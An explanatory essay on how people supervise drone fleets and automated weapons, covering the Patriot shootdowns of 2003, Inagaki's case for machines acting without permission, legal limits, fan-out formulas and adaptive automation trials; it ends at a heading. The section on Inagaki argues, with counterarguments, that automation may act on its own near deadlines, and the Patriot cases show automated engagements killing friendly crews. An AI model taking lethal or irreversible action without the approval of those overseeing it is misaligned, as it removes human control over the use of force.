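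The crew had little information to act on in that minute. They sent a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply. The board concluded that the aircraft's transponder had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

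Training made the crew less likely to question the system. According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed their training, but it focused on generic threats and covered too little about false alarms or the weapons Iraq actually had. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were also broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

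It is unclear which rule applied. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, which suggests consent, while Hawley implies that the batteries were already in automatic mode. In either case, the crew had time to refuse but little reason to doubt what they saw.

After this accident, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, apparently to allow a second look before any shot. Electromagnetic interference then created a false ballistic missile on the screen, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode would fire, and one fired an interceptor. Its seeker found no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

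An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and a case of hindsight bias. The design had made a routine instruction amount to approving an attack. On a drone console, the control that arms a weapon should never also release it, in any software mode.

The Air Force then took over authority for every shot, including shots in self-defence. This reduced the risk of a wrong shot, but Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission, so the change effectively took Patriot out of action. There were no more ballistic missiles to intercept after the change.

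*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US units carried out 11 engagements in the war, including nine successful ones against ballistic missiles. Earlier tests had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but operator training never covered this. The Army board, which Hawley quotes, criticised "rote drills" and asked for a new look at how much expertise the job required. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended more operator control and practice with confusing scenarios that included surprises.

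Hawley puts less blame on the operators than on the developers, trainers and commanders whose decisions had shaped the job years earlier. *Machine Failing (2024)* also cites the shootdowns as evidence that flaws in acquisition and software development contribute to military accidents. By 2017, the Army had added similar incidents to its training, but Hawley found that the training was not much longer and that such errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. In his view, a system supervised by a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice.

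### Inagaki's case for letting the machine act

Toshiyuki Inagaki, a Japanese engineer who studies how people and machines share control, has argued that a machine should sometimes act without permission. One of his examples is an engine failure just before an airliner reaches the speed beyond which it can no longer stop on the runway. The argument rests on four premises:

1. Some actions have a deadline that nobody can move.
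2. Close to the deadline, even a skilled and attentive person may be unable to understand the situation, decide and act.
3. The machine can act in time, and acting would cause less expected harm than waiting.
4. People keep authority over machines for the sake of safety, so a rule that requires permission should give way when it makes the outcome less safe.

If all four are true, the machine should have authority to act in that situation, though not in general. The third premise depends on probabilities and costs. Let p be the probability that the threat is real, F the harm from acting on a false threat, and M the harm from failing to act on a real one. Acting causes less expected harm when:

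- p > F ÷ (F + M)

If hitting a hillside is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary turn, a drone should turn whenever the chance of a crash is above 1%. If a wrong attack is nine times as bad as letting a launcher escape, an attack proposed by the software would need a more than 90% chance of being correct. The argument is therefore strongest for protective actions that do little harm when mistaken, such as turning away or stopping.

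An overall reliability figure doesn't show whether the software is certain enough. In 2003, nine of the ten objects that US Patriot units engaged as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles. The only object they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado aircraft. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but the overall success rate of 82% clearly leaves out an important difference between the two categories. Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they handle unusual or ambiguous situations poorly, and human judgement would be most useful in those situations.

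The first two premises can also fail. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado treated the deadline as fixed, although waiting would probably have shown their mistake. A person may be unable to decide in time because a designer gave her too many drones or let the software announce five attacks together. The designer can then space out the announcements or add a second operator, so the second premise no longer holds.

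Opponents of broad delegation reject the fourth premise because human judgement in war has purposes besides preventing accidents. Commanders have to decide whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. On this view, even if a machine made fewer mistakes, no person would have made those decisions.

### Limits that leave room for judgement

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. It also proposed restricting their use to situations without civilians or civilian objects, and requiring supervision that allows people to intervene in time.

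The ICRC doesn't ask for a person to approve every shot. Its position and Inagaki's argument could both allow a ship to defend itself automatically against missiles over an empty sea. They are more likely to conflict in a crowded valley, where an attack may be urgent but the software can't judge who is nearby.

US policy makes a narrower exception for speed. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as quoted in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive's January 2023 version, senior officials normally have to review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts from these reviews certain operator-supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against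 time-critical or saturation attacks. These systems may select and engage only materiel targets, not people, and operators must be able to stop an engagement.

The exemption removes the senior review but not the requirement for human judgement. It would not cover the drones in the valley, because hunting for launchers is not local defence. Hawley criticises Patriot but also accepts highly automated defence against large numbers of ballistic missiles, because operators could be overwhelmed if they had to approve each shot.

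Limits on target types work only if the software identifies targets correctly. Patriot's crews and software treated two crewed aircraft as missiles, so a rule against targeting people would not have protected the aircraft. Limits on place and time would not depend on the software in the same way. For example, a rule could bar a battery from firing automatically along the routes friendly aircraft use to return to base.

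The veto calculation can directly provide a limit on scale. With a 30-second window and 12-second reviews, the software could keep at most two attacks pending, announcing another only after the operator finished reviewing one. Every review would finish within 24 seconds of the announcement, provided nothing else interrupted her. Five attacks would still take her a minute to review, but none would go ahead unreviewed because she was busy with the others.

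Paul and colleagues describe an air combat simulator in which software may eventually bypass the pilot when time is too short for a human decision. In their first trial, average workload fell from 14.37 out of 20 without assistance to 12.62 with an AI that recommended taking control, and missed strikes fell from 33.3% to 8.3%. But pilots could reject the recommendations, so the trial did not test an AI that acts alone. In each round, pilots also flew the same mission first without assistance and then with it, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

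For the valley, a designer could set a different rule for each kind of action:

| Action | If the operator does not answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turning away from a hillside or another drone | The drone turns at once | An unnecessary turn costs little |
| Leaving a route to look at a suspected launcher | The drone goes after 30 seconds, with at most two such requests pending | She can send it back |
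| Attacking a suspected launcher | The drone waits, and the request expires if the picture changes | Nobody can undo a wrong attack |
| Intercepting a missile aimed at the ground station | A separate defence system fires within limits on area, time and target type | Waiting may kill the people it protects |

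## How many systems one person can supervise

An approval rule works only if the operator has few enough drones to attend to each one in time. Researchers estimate how many machines one operator can handle from interaction time, which is how long a machine needs her attention, and neglect time, which is how long it then works acceptably without her. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich used neglect time as the measure of a robot's autonomy. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood defined fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate at once.

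### Fan-out and wait time

If each drone in the valley needs 20 seconds of attention and then works alone for 120 seconds, its full cycle lasts 140 seconds. The operator can fit seven 20-second interactions into that cycle, so her fan-out is seven. In general, with interaction time IT and neglect time NT:

- Fan-out = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

The added 1 is the drone the operator is attending to while the other six work. With seven drones, she is busy 100% of the time, and each drone has to need her attention exactly when she finishes with the previous one. If the designer keeps her utilisation below 70%, she can supervise only four drones, given the same times.

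Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding the time a drone waits in the queue or unnoticed, WT, to the interaction time:

- Corrected fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

With an average wait of 40 seconds, the operator's fan-out falls from seven to three (120 ÷ 60 + 1). Each of the three drones spends 60 of every 180 seconds waiting or receiving attention, so on average two are working. If a higher tempo halves the neglect time to 60 seconds, fan-out falls to two, even if the wait stays the same.

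Cummings and Mitchell applied both formulas to the fast sessions of their experiment with four drones. Including wait time reduced the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The 36% reduction was for the version in which the drones armed and fired by themselves, so wait time lowered the estimate even when those steps were automated. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version. Cummings and Mitchell describe the corrected figure as an upper limit on how many drones a person can control, not a forecast.

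The corrected formula uses a fixed wait, although the wait depends on the number of drones. The table uses the queue formulas for a fixed number of machines, with interaction and neglect times that vary randomly around their averages.

| Drones | Working on average, 120 s neglect time | Mean wait | Working on average, 60 s neglect time | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 6 s | 2.0 | 12 s |
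| 5 | 3.8 | 16 s | 2.7 | 32 s |
| 7 | 4.9 | 32 s | 2.9 | 63 s |

Going from five drones to seven adds about one working drone at the lower tempo, but only a quarter of one at the higher tempo, where it also doubles the wait. These waits include only the time when the operator is busy with another drone. If a trial with three drones measured an average wait of 40 seconds at the lower tempo, about six of those seconds would come from queueing, and most of the rest would probably come from problems the operator had not yet noticed.

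### Assumptions behind the formula

Fan-out assumes that the machines are similar. For a mixed fleet, the designer can instead add up the share of the operator's time that each machine takes, which is IT ÷ (NT + IT), where IT is interaction time and NT is neglect time. Two scouts that each need 20 seconds of attention after every 300 seconds unattended take 6% each, while two attack drones that each need 30 seconds after every 60 take 33% each. Together the four take 79% of the operator's time, most of it for the attack drones, so the number of drones alone is a poor measure of workload.

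The machines also have to be independent. If a new no-fly zone blocks all four routes, four neglect periods end at once, and if two drones have to attack together, a delay to one delays the other. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula assumes ideal switching between robots and ignores false alarms. If each drone also raises one false alarm per cycle that takes the operator ten seconds to dismiss, she spends 30 seconds per cycle on each drone, and the uncorrected fan-out drops from seven to about five.

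A third assumption is that neglect time stays the same when the number of machines changes. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this with 12 people who directed two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The eight-minute missions resembled the maze rescues in their 2008 study. For each object, the operators had to identify a city on a map, a task that stood in for analysing an image.

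People collected more objects as the number of robots rose to six, but no more beyond that. They also left more robots behind in the maze when they had six or eight. Crandall and Cummings put the best number between four and six, depending on how much losing a robot matters compared with collecting an object.

Interaction time hardly changed with the number of robots, but neglect time rose sharply. People with two robots had time to spare and kept correcting the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. People with eight left them alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. Neglect time therefore reflected both how long a robot could operate without help and how long people chose to leave it alone.

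As a result, the uncorrected formula predicted a higher fan-out when Crandall and Cummings used data from larger teams. Only the data from six and eight robots gave predictions in the right range. The version that included wait time gave similar predictions from every team size, but they were too low. None of the four methods they tested consistently predicted the observed limit, so a designer who measures neglect time with two drones can't safely calculate what will happen with eight.

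The number of machines may also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to report its colour and rate their workload. Compared with when the number of drones had not changed, workload ratings tended to be the same or higher after a small decrease and the same or lower after a small increase. When the number changed by eight or more, these differences disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases.

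Hunt and colleagues suggest that an operator's earlier workload carries over after a small reduction in the number of drones, but not after a large change. The differences were modest, and participants only watched the drones without commanding them. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that removing one drone will relieve the operator immediately.

### Commanding groups

An operator who commands drones as a group can supervise more of them than the fan-out for single drones. If she tells 20 drones to search a village and the software divides up the streets, she spends interaction time on the group rather than on each drone. If each group needs 20 seconds of interaction and can then run unattended for 120 seconds, as before, five groups take 71% of her time, whether each contains two drones or 20. The formula therefore limits the number of groups she can supervise, not the number of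 drones in each.

The number of drones matters again when she has to help them individually. If 100 drones each need 20 seconds of help once an hour, that takes another 56% of her time and brings her total load to 127%. If each drone needs help only once in five hours, her total load is 83%. How many drones one person can command therefore depends heavily on how often a drone gets stuck and whether it can free itself.

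### One commander and about 100 robots

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tested commanding robots in groups in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the final field exercise, held in November 2021 at an urban training site at Fort Campbell. They conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots of different types.

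The commander wore a virtual reality headset that showed the site as a three-dimensional model, and could not see the robots directly. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan that assigned groups of small drones and ground robots to search particular buildings. The commander started each phase of the plan and added orders such as "surveil this building", and the software could choose suitable vehicles nearby to carry them out. The robots planned their own paths, and drones with low batteries could swap places with others.

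In missions lasting one to three and a half hours, the swarm had to gather intelligence, find a high-value target and then secure it. Simulated enemies and explosives disabled many robots, drone batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, and vehicles blocked one another when many launched together. On 16 November, the team set out 91 real vehicles, and the commander deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes, many of them more than once. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. These figures count every vehicle used during a period, so fewer were moving at once.

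Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap recorded heart rate, heart rate variability, breathing and posture, while a microphone recorded speech and a meter measured noise. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of cognitive, physical, speech and auditory workload. The team combined the estimates into a score from 0 to 100 and counted 60 or more as overload.

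Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 reached that threshold. This is about 3%, or 31 minutes in total, spread over eight of the shifts. The overload was concentrated in a few periods:

| Period | What the commander was doing | Overload |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November, first 35 minutes | Launching every vehicle and keeping as many as possible active in front of visitors | 16% of estimates |
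| 16 November, rest of the shift | Running later phases of the mission | 5% of estimates |
| 17 November, 12:44 to 12:48 | Trying to issue orders during repeated system faults | Continuous for 4 minutes 15 seconds, the longest spell in the exercise |

The exercise came closest to testing high tempo in the first 35 minutes on 16 November, when the commander at one point issued 14 orders in about a minute. But stress was also high. The commander had given it the maximum rating shortly before the visitors arrived. Adams and colleagues think stress raised the physical workload estimates, so the extra overload can't be attributed to tempo alone.

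The longest overload came while the team was restarting the system with simulated vehicles, on a day when high winds and a failing communications network had kept nearly all the real ones on the ground. It had little to do with the number of robots, and a designer who planned only for the normal work of commanding a swarm would not have anticipated it.

The 3% figure is less certain than the number of estimates suggests. The team had trained the neural networks on a different job, in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used a fixed average for visual workload, taken from a model of that other job. The score therefore could not reflect any difference in visual workload between watching 20 vehicles and watching 100. The noise meter also failed in every shift, and the team filled the gaps with random values based on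 the meter's good readings.

The commanders rated their own workload at 33 out of 100 on average, lower than the estimated average of 47. The team asked for these ratings about every ten minutes and missed one during a busy period on 17 November because of a distraction. The ratings are therefore not enough to determine whether 60 was the right threshold.

In a debrief, one commander described feeling "red lined" when they could not trust the software to choose vehicles. It sometimes mixed real and simulated drones, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander then had to pick vehicles individually, which group commands normally make unnecessary. The commander also recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, when position reports arrived at least half a minute late.

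Only two people commanded the swarm. Both had helped develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Their success shows that one expert can direct a swarm of this size in the field, but not what share of ordinary soldiers could learn to. The exercise also did not compare swarm sizes at the same tempo. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but give no rate of late or wrong decisions to compare with the workload scores.

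The single commander also depended on team members who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards, ran the software that relayed orders, and walked through the launch area to revive disabled drones. The robots' targets were machine-readable tags that stood in for people, weapons and clues. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition or added live video could increase the commander's workload. An operator who has to judge from video whether a vehicle is a launcher has a much harder task per target.

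### Ratios for combat drones

Pilots supervising the proposed three to eight Collaborative Combat Aircraft per crewed fighter would also have to fly and fight. If that work takes half of a pilot's time, a fan-out of seven falls to three. Trevithick reports that it is unclear how many drones the US Air Force now expects one person to manage, and he gives no event rate or workload measurement for either end of the range. In the formula, the simpler decisions that Lt. Gen. Cropsey calls for correspond to a shorter interaction time.

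Ukrainian units already assign several drones to one person, mainly because they are short of people. According to Euromaidan Press's *One pilot, five bombers*, a unit called Lasar's Group uses route-planning software so that one pilot can handle up to five heavy bomber drones. The targets are 35 to 60 kilometres away, and the flight takes more than 25 minutes each way. The pilot connects to each bomber for a few minutes to line up its strike, then moves on to the next.

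Long flights make the ratio of five bombers to one pilot plausible. If each bomber flies for 50 minutes and needs the pilot for three, the fan-out is about 17, and five bombers take only 15 minutes of the pilot's time per raid. The pilot can also space out the strikes. If all five bombers reached their targets together, the last would wait 12 minutes, perhaps under fire. The ratio therefore depends on a tempo that the attacker largely controls, and it would not apply to drones that must react to whatever appears.

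The same article describes small reconnaissance drones that fly themselves to an observation point and stay there for 30 to 40 minutes while the pilot only turns the camera. Ground robots are less independent. Those made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid cross short stretches without a radio link, and then the operator takes over again. An officer of another drone unit also warned that automatic launch from ground robots needs more people.

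A cut in crew size can make the ratio of drones to people look higher than it is. The founder of Swarmer, a Ukrainian company that makes swarm software, told Defense One (2025) that the software had cut the crew for a drone mission from nine people to three: a navigator, a mission planner and a drone operator. The newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, citing a Wall Street Journal report, gives the same crew sizes and adds that one unit typically flew three drones at a time, while others had flown up to eight. A crew of three flying three drones still has one person per drone, and much of the saving comes from needing fewer people for each drone.

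Most cheap military drones still have at least one operator each, according to *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary by Richard Drake for the British defence institute RUSI. Drake favours giving each operator several drones and argues that armed forces should use operator workload as one measure when buying such systems. The published accounts of the Ukrainian units do not include a measure of operator workload.

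### Several operators with a shared pool

Civil planners often want a group of operators to share a fleet, an arrangement they call m:N, for m operators and N aircraft. Sharing reduces waiting because a request goes to whoever is free. If two operators work separately and each receives two 20-second requests a minute, a request waits 40 seconds on average, as in the earlier queue example. If they share all four requests, the average wait falls to 16 seconds.

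However, an operator who takes a request from an unfamiliar drone first has to find out what it was doing. If this adds four seconds to each request, the average wait rises to 43 seconds, and the benefit of sharing is gone. A shared pool therefore works better for delivery drones doing similar tasks than for drones carrying out different attacks.

In the last OFFSET shift, two commanders shared one swarm and divided the site between them. One said this lowered the workload, and that commander's workload estimates never reached the overload threshold. The other said it raised the workload, because coordinating took extra talking and it was hard to tell whose orders had caused events near the boundary. The team had sensor data only for the first commander.

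Zhang, Chen and colleagues, in *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, studied preferences for sharing work between people and software. Ten people with drone experience watched videos of 6 or 12 delivery drones. Their average NASA-TLX workload ratings were 8.81 with 6 drones and 10.26 with 12, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .061). The analysis accounted for differences between parts of the mission but apparently not between people, which may have hidden a real increase.

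Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may not be able to judge workload from a video, or that six drones were already too many. One participant called four drones "the cutoff". Because no participant controlled a drone or worked with another operator, the study can't establish a safe ratio of drones to operators for a shared pool. In the NASA study by Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson, each pilot supervised 12 delivery drones, but only two events in 15 minutes required the pilot to change routes.

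| Case | People and machines | Tempo | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET | 1 commander, about 100 vehicles over a shift | Orders and active vehicles logged, but not varied as an experiment | Estimated from sensors and rated by the commanders |
| Combat drones with fighters | 1 fighter to 3–8 drones, proposed | Not given | Not given |
| Lasar's Group | 1 pilot, up to 5 bombers | Flight and connection times only | Not given |
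| Swarmer's users | Crew of 3, usually 3 drones in one unit | Not given | Not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 viewer, 6 or 12 drones on video | Not varied | Rated |
| Chandarana and colleagues | 1 pilot, 12 drones | 2 route closures in 15 minutes | Rated |

### How to state a ratio

A ratio is useful only when stated with the conditions under which it holds. The next table shows how much those conditions matter for the operator in the valley if each request takes her 20 seconds. The designer allows at most 70% utilisation and wants her to start on at least 90% of requests before the deadline.

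| Requests from each drone | Deadline for starting | Drones she can supervise |
|---|---|---|
| One every 4 minutes | 10 minutes | 8 |
| One every 4 minutes | 30 seconds | 3 |
| One every 2 minutes | 30 seconds | 1 |

The operator and the drones are the same in every row, yet the ratio ranges from eight drones per operator down to one. More autonomy could bring the last row back up to three if the software resolved half of the requests correctly and the other half were no harder than before.

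Failures can matter as much as tempo, so a ratio calculated without the failure rate holds only if nothing goes wrong. If each of three drones has one fault an hour that takes five minutes to fix, the operator spends a quarter of her time on repairs. About 22% of requests would then arrive when she has more than 30 seconds of repair work left, so repairs alone would make her miss the 90% target.

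For this post, a full statement could read: "One trained operator can supervise three drones that need her approval to attack. Each drone raises at most one request every four minutes, each request takes about 20 seconds, and the three drones together have at most one five-minute fault in eight hours. She starts on at least 90% of requests within 30 seconds." The designer should test these figures with several trained operators, in trials that include at least one burst of requests and one fault, and state the tempo at which the operators first missed the 90% target.

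## Relieving the operator during peaks

An operator who can supervise three drones at normal tempo may fail to do so when many events happen at once. Giving her fewer drones for the whole shift would prevent this, but would leave her with too little to do most of the time. Designers can instead reduce her workload only during peaks. The operator can direct several drones with one prepared command, software can reorder or delay the requests she receives, a colleague can take over a drone, or automation can take over some of her tasks and return them later.

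### Plays

A play is a prepared command that assigns several machines their roles in a joint task. Suppose a burst of decoys appears, and the operator wants all four drones to circle outside the no-fly zone with their cameras on the vehicles. If each drone takes ten seconds to instruct, the last one gets its orders after 40 seconds. With a "hold" play she set up before the mission, one five-second command directs all four.

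Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, tested plays with six pairs of people who shared three or five simulated drones. One partner watched a building in a town and the other watched a suburban road. They marked civilian vehicles and tracked military ones. If a military vehicle acquired a gun, they confirmed the target with a second drone's camera and then attacked it. One play pointed the chosen drones' cameras at the target and put a laser and a weapon on standby, but the person still had to fire.

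In the town, an attack took 33 seconds with plays and 65 seconds by hand, but on the road the difference was not significant. People with plays also marked more civilian vehicles correctly (66% against 58%), but they answered fewer text messages (55% against 64%), perhaps because they concentrated on the cameras. Workload ratings did not differ significantly. The participants were young men who played video games for at least ten hours a week and had no military experience, so trained crews might benefit more or less than they did.

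A third group of sessions offered general camera tools, such as one that linked two cameras so they moved together. Attacks in the town were as fast as with plays, but people dealt correctly with only 32% of the armed vehicles, compared with 60% using plays and 56% by hand. Fern and colleagues think it was less obvious how each tool would help with a task. An operator has little time to work that out during a surge.

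Plays suit recurring tasks, but a small set will not cover an opponent's every move. A designer can search mission logs for command sequences that operators repeat under pressure and turn those into plays. When no other play fits, the hold play still gives the operator time to think, although a real launcher may escape while the drones circle.

### Ordering and delaying requests

Suppose four requests arrive together and each takes 20 seconds. Headquarters wants an answer within five minutes, an attack request expires in two minutes, a drone low on fuel must turn home within a minute, and another drone will enter the no-fly zone in 25 seconds. If the operator works in that order, she finishes with the last drone 55 seconds after it enters the zone. If she handles the most urgent request first each time, she meets all four deadlines. The work still takes 80 seconds in total, so a better order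 cannot help when there is too much to do in the time available.

*Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment* (Lim, Choi and Yang, 2019) reports a test of software that helps operators choose which drone to deal with next. Thirty people each supervised six simulated drones, which raised 170 requests in about ten minutes. For each request, the person had to check a photograph for a target before the drone left the area. The adaptive station showed the time remaining, turned the display red when five seconds or less were left, and marked the drone to deal with next. It chose that drone based on the deadlines, the person's gaze and the time the person usually needed. For example, if someone needs three seconds per request, and one drone has two seconds left and another has four, the person should deal with the drone that has four, because there isn't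 enough time to finish the other request.

The average time per request fell from 3.20 seconds with the conventional station to 2.93 with the adaptive one. The share of requests completed rose from 95.4% to 97.3%, so people missed about five requests instead of eight. If the times cover only handling, utilisation fell from about 91% to 83%, so saving a quarter of a second per request nearly doubled people's spare time. Their pupils were also about 3% smaller, which Lim and colleagues interpret as a lower workload, but the coloured panels may have changed the screen's brightness.

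Practice may explain part of the improvement. Lim and colleagues describe a procedure in which participants used the conventional station first, but they report in the results section that the order was random. Participants also found the coloured panels much more helpful than the priority marker, so the software's ranking may have contributed little. The station that Lim and colleagues call adaptive did not take over any tasks.

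Software can go further and decide which machine the operator deals with next. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) tested this with 12 people who each directed eight simulated robots in a maze. In the first version, people chose robots freely. In the second, the software highlighted the robots it recommended. In the third, people pressed a "next" button and the software picked the robot.

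Scores did not differ significantly between the versions. People rated their workload lower when the software picked for them, but each interaction took 1.6 seconds longer than when they chose freely, partly because they had to find out what the robot was doing. Eight of the 12 participants liked the recommendations best, and eight liked the compulsory version least. Some said the highlighting had alerted them to robots they would otherwise have missed.

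The software based its recommendations on a model of how earlier participants had worked, and small changes could easily make that model inaccurate. A computer upgrade between the two experiments made the mouse wheel more sensitive, which cut the time for a visual search from 20 seconds to 15 and made the model's original predictions wrong. Crandall and colleagues conclude that such models should guide operators, not dictate to them. For the valley, the console could highlight the most urgent request and let the operator open a different one.

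Software can also hold back requests that can wait. The console should show how many requests are being held and release each one well before its deadline, and headquarters should be told automatically that its answer will be late. Holding requests postpones work but doesn't reduce it. If the software holds one 20-second request a minute through a six-minute surge, the operator starts the quiet period with two minutes of work waiting.

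### Passing drones to a colleague

A colleague can take over a drone completely, but only after learning what it is doing. Suppose the operator needs 15 seconds to brief him on a drone that makes one 20-second request every two minutes. Handing it over saves her ten seconds a minute, so she recovers the briefing time after 90 seconds. In a one-minute burst, the briefing would take more of her time than the handover saved, unless that drone was making most of the requests.

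In Fern and colleagues' experiment, one partner asked for a drone, and the other had to approve the transfer. This kept it clear who controlled each drone but gave a busy person one more request to answer. The pairs moved drones to whoever had the more urgent task. Because every pair could share drones, the experiment did not measure how much sharing helped.

Software can suggest when a team should reassign work. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams* describes a test in which 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions. In some missions, software told them when to switch tasks and allowed the team to reallocate work flexibly. Those missions had higher "cognitive efficiency", a measure that compares performance with workload. The benefit varied by role and by team.

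Cognitive efficiency can improve through better performance, lower workload or both, so an improvement is not enough to conclude that the software relieved anyone. The missions also used the cues and the reallocation together, so either could have produced the benefit. Because roles differed, a designer should check each person's workload separately. The team average could improve even as one member became overloaded with everyone else's tasks.

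A colleague can also give less help when the same event overloads both operators. For example, decoys spread across the whole valley would leave two neighbouring operators too busy to help each other.

### The adaptive automation loop

Adaptive automation takes over tasks during the work and gives them back as conditions change. In the valley, it might take over the drones' routes in five steps:

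1. Detect: the software registers a sign of overload, such as four requests waiting at once.
2. Decide: it compares the sign with a threshold and selects a task to take over, here the routes.
3. Hand over: the route planner takes control, either at once or after the operator agrees.
4. Announce: the console tells her that the planner now controls the routes, and why.
5. Hand back: when the load has fallen, she gets the routes back with a summary of what changed.

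The announcement has to be hard to miss. *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) describes an experiment by Durlach in which people watched for changes to icons on a military map. They detected 79% of the changes normally, but only 37% when a distraction, such as a closing window, occurred at the same moment. An operator could easily miss a small icon changing colour during a burst of alerts.

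### Choosing a trigger

Signs of overload can come from the mission, the operator's performance, her body or her own request for relief. The table shows how soon each sign could start the loop if ten requests arrive together, all with 30-second deadlines.

| Trigger | Example | Earliest start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission event | Four requests are waiting | At once | The designer has to foresee the event, and she may be coping |
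| Falling performance | Two requests have expired | 30 seconds | The harm has begun |
| Bodily signals | Heart rate variability is far below her baseline | Probably over a minute, with a two-minute window | Speech and movement cause false alarms |
| Operator's request | She presses a help button | A few seconds | She may be too busy to realise that she needs help |

*Enhancing the effectiveness of human robot teaming with a closed loop system* (2019) notes that people who are deeply engaged in a task may not be aware of their own workload, so an overloaded operator may not press a help button. The button is still worth having, because it takes little to add and gives operators who do notice a quick way to get relief.

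Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested an adaptive aid, which switched on when the operator's performance dropped. Participants identified targets from a drone, rerouted a ground robot, answered messages and reported when an icon moved on a map. They worked without an aid, with software that recognised the drone's targets for them throughout, or with the same software switched on only if they were missing too many icon movements. Both kinds of aid improved situation awareness and the detection of icon movements, and both lowered workload. The adaptive aid improved detection and reduced workload more than the permanent one did.

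This is surprising because the permanent aid gave at least as much help. People may have stayed more involved in the mission when they identified some of the targets themselves. The icon task is also suitable as a trigger because it works as a secondary task, like the routine radio checks in the valley. But slower answers to radio checks would still come too late to warn of a 30-second burst.

In the 2000s, Glenn Wilson and Chris Russell trained an artificial neural network to recognise high workload from the brain, heart and eye signals of people supervising simulated drones. Help that started when the network detected high workload improved performance more than help at random times, and it worked better with a threshold set for each person. These results show that the timing of help matters, but not that a classifier would work with new operators on another day. Singh and colleagues found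 that accuracy can fall to around 60% under those conditions.

### Forecasting a peak

A trigger that reacts to overload fires only after the overload has begun. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction*, Giolando and Adams (2026) tried to forecast workload instead. Sixty-four people worked for 52.5 minutes on simulated cockpit tasks, with the amount of work changing every 7.5 minutes between too little, normal and too much. Sensors estimated seven components of their workload, including cognitive, visual and auditory load. A neural network then used recent estimates to predict overall workload one, two or four minutes ahead.

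The table gives the correlation between the predictions and a reference score calculated from the tasks. The second column shows how well workload can be forecast by assuming that it will not change.

| Forecast | No change assumed | From the last 30 seconds | From the last 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute ahead | .54 | .62 | .70 |
| 2 minutes ahead | .40 | .51 | .58 |
| 4 minutes ahead | .14 | .28 | .62 |

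A correlation of .70 is useful but leaves many errors. If the scores followed a bell curve and an alarm sounded a third of the time to warn of the busiest third, about two-thirds of its warnings would be correct. The four-minute forecast would also be less accurate in combat. Giolando and Adams found a strong pattern in the workload that repeated about every four minutes, which the network could use to predict workload, but an opponent has no reason to keep to such a pattern.

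One minute of warning would be enough to brief a colleague or call a play. But the forecast works only if the operator's recent workload already shows signs of the surge, and it won't when ten decoys appear at once. In a fast engagement, earlier warning has to come from the mission itself. The drones' software could count vehicles as they enter the valley, before it has classified any of them, and start relief when the count jumps. A forecast from bodily signals would be more useful for a load that builds over several minutes.

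### Losing track of who is doing what

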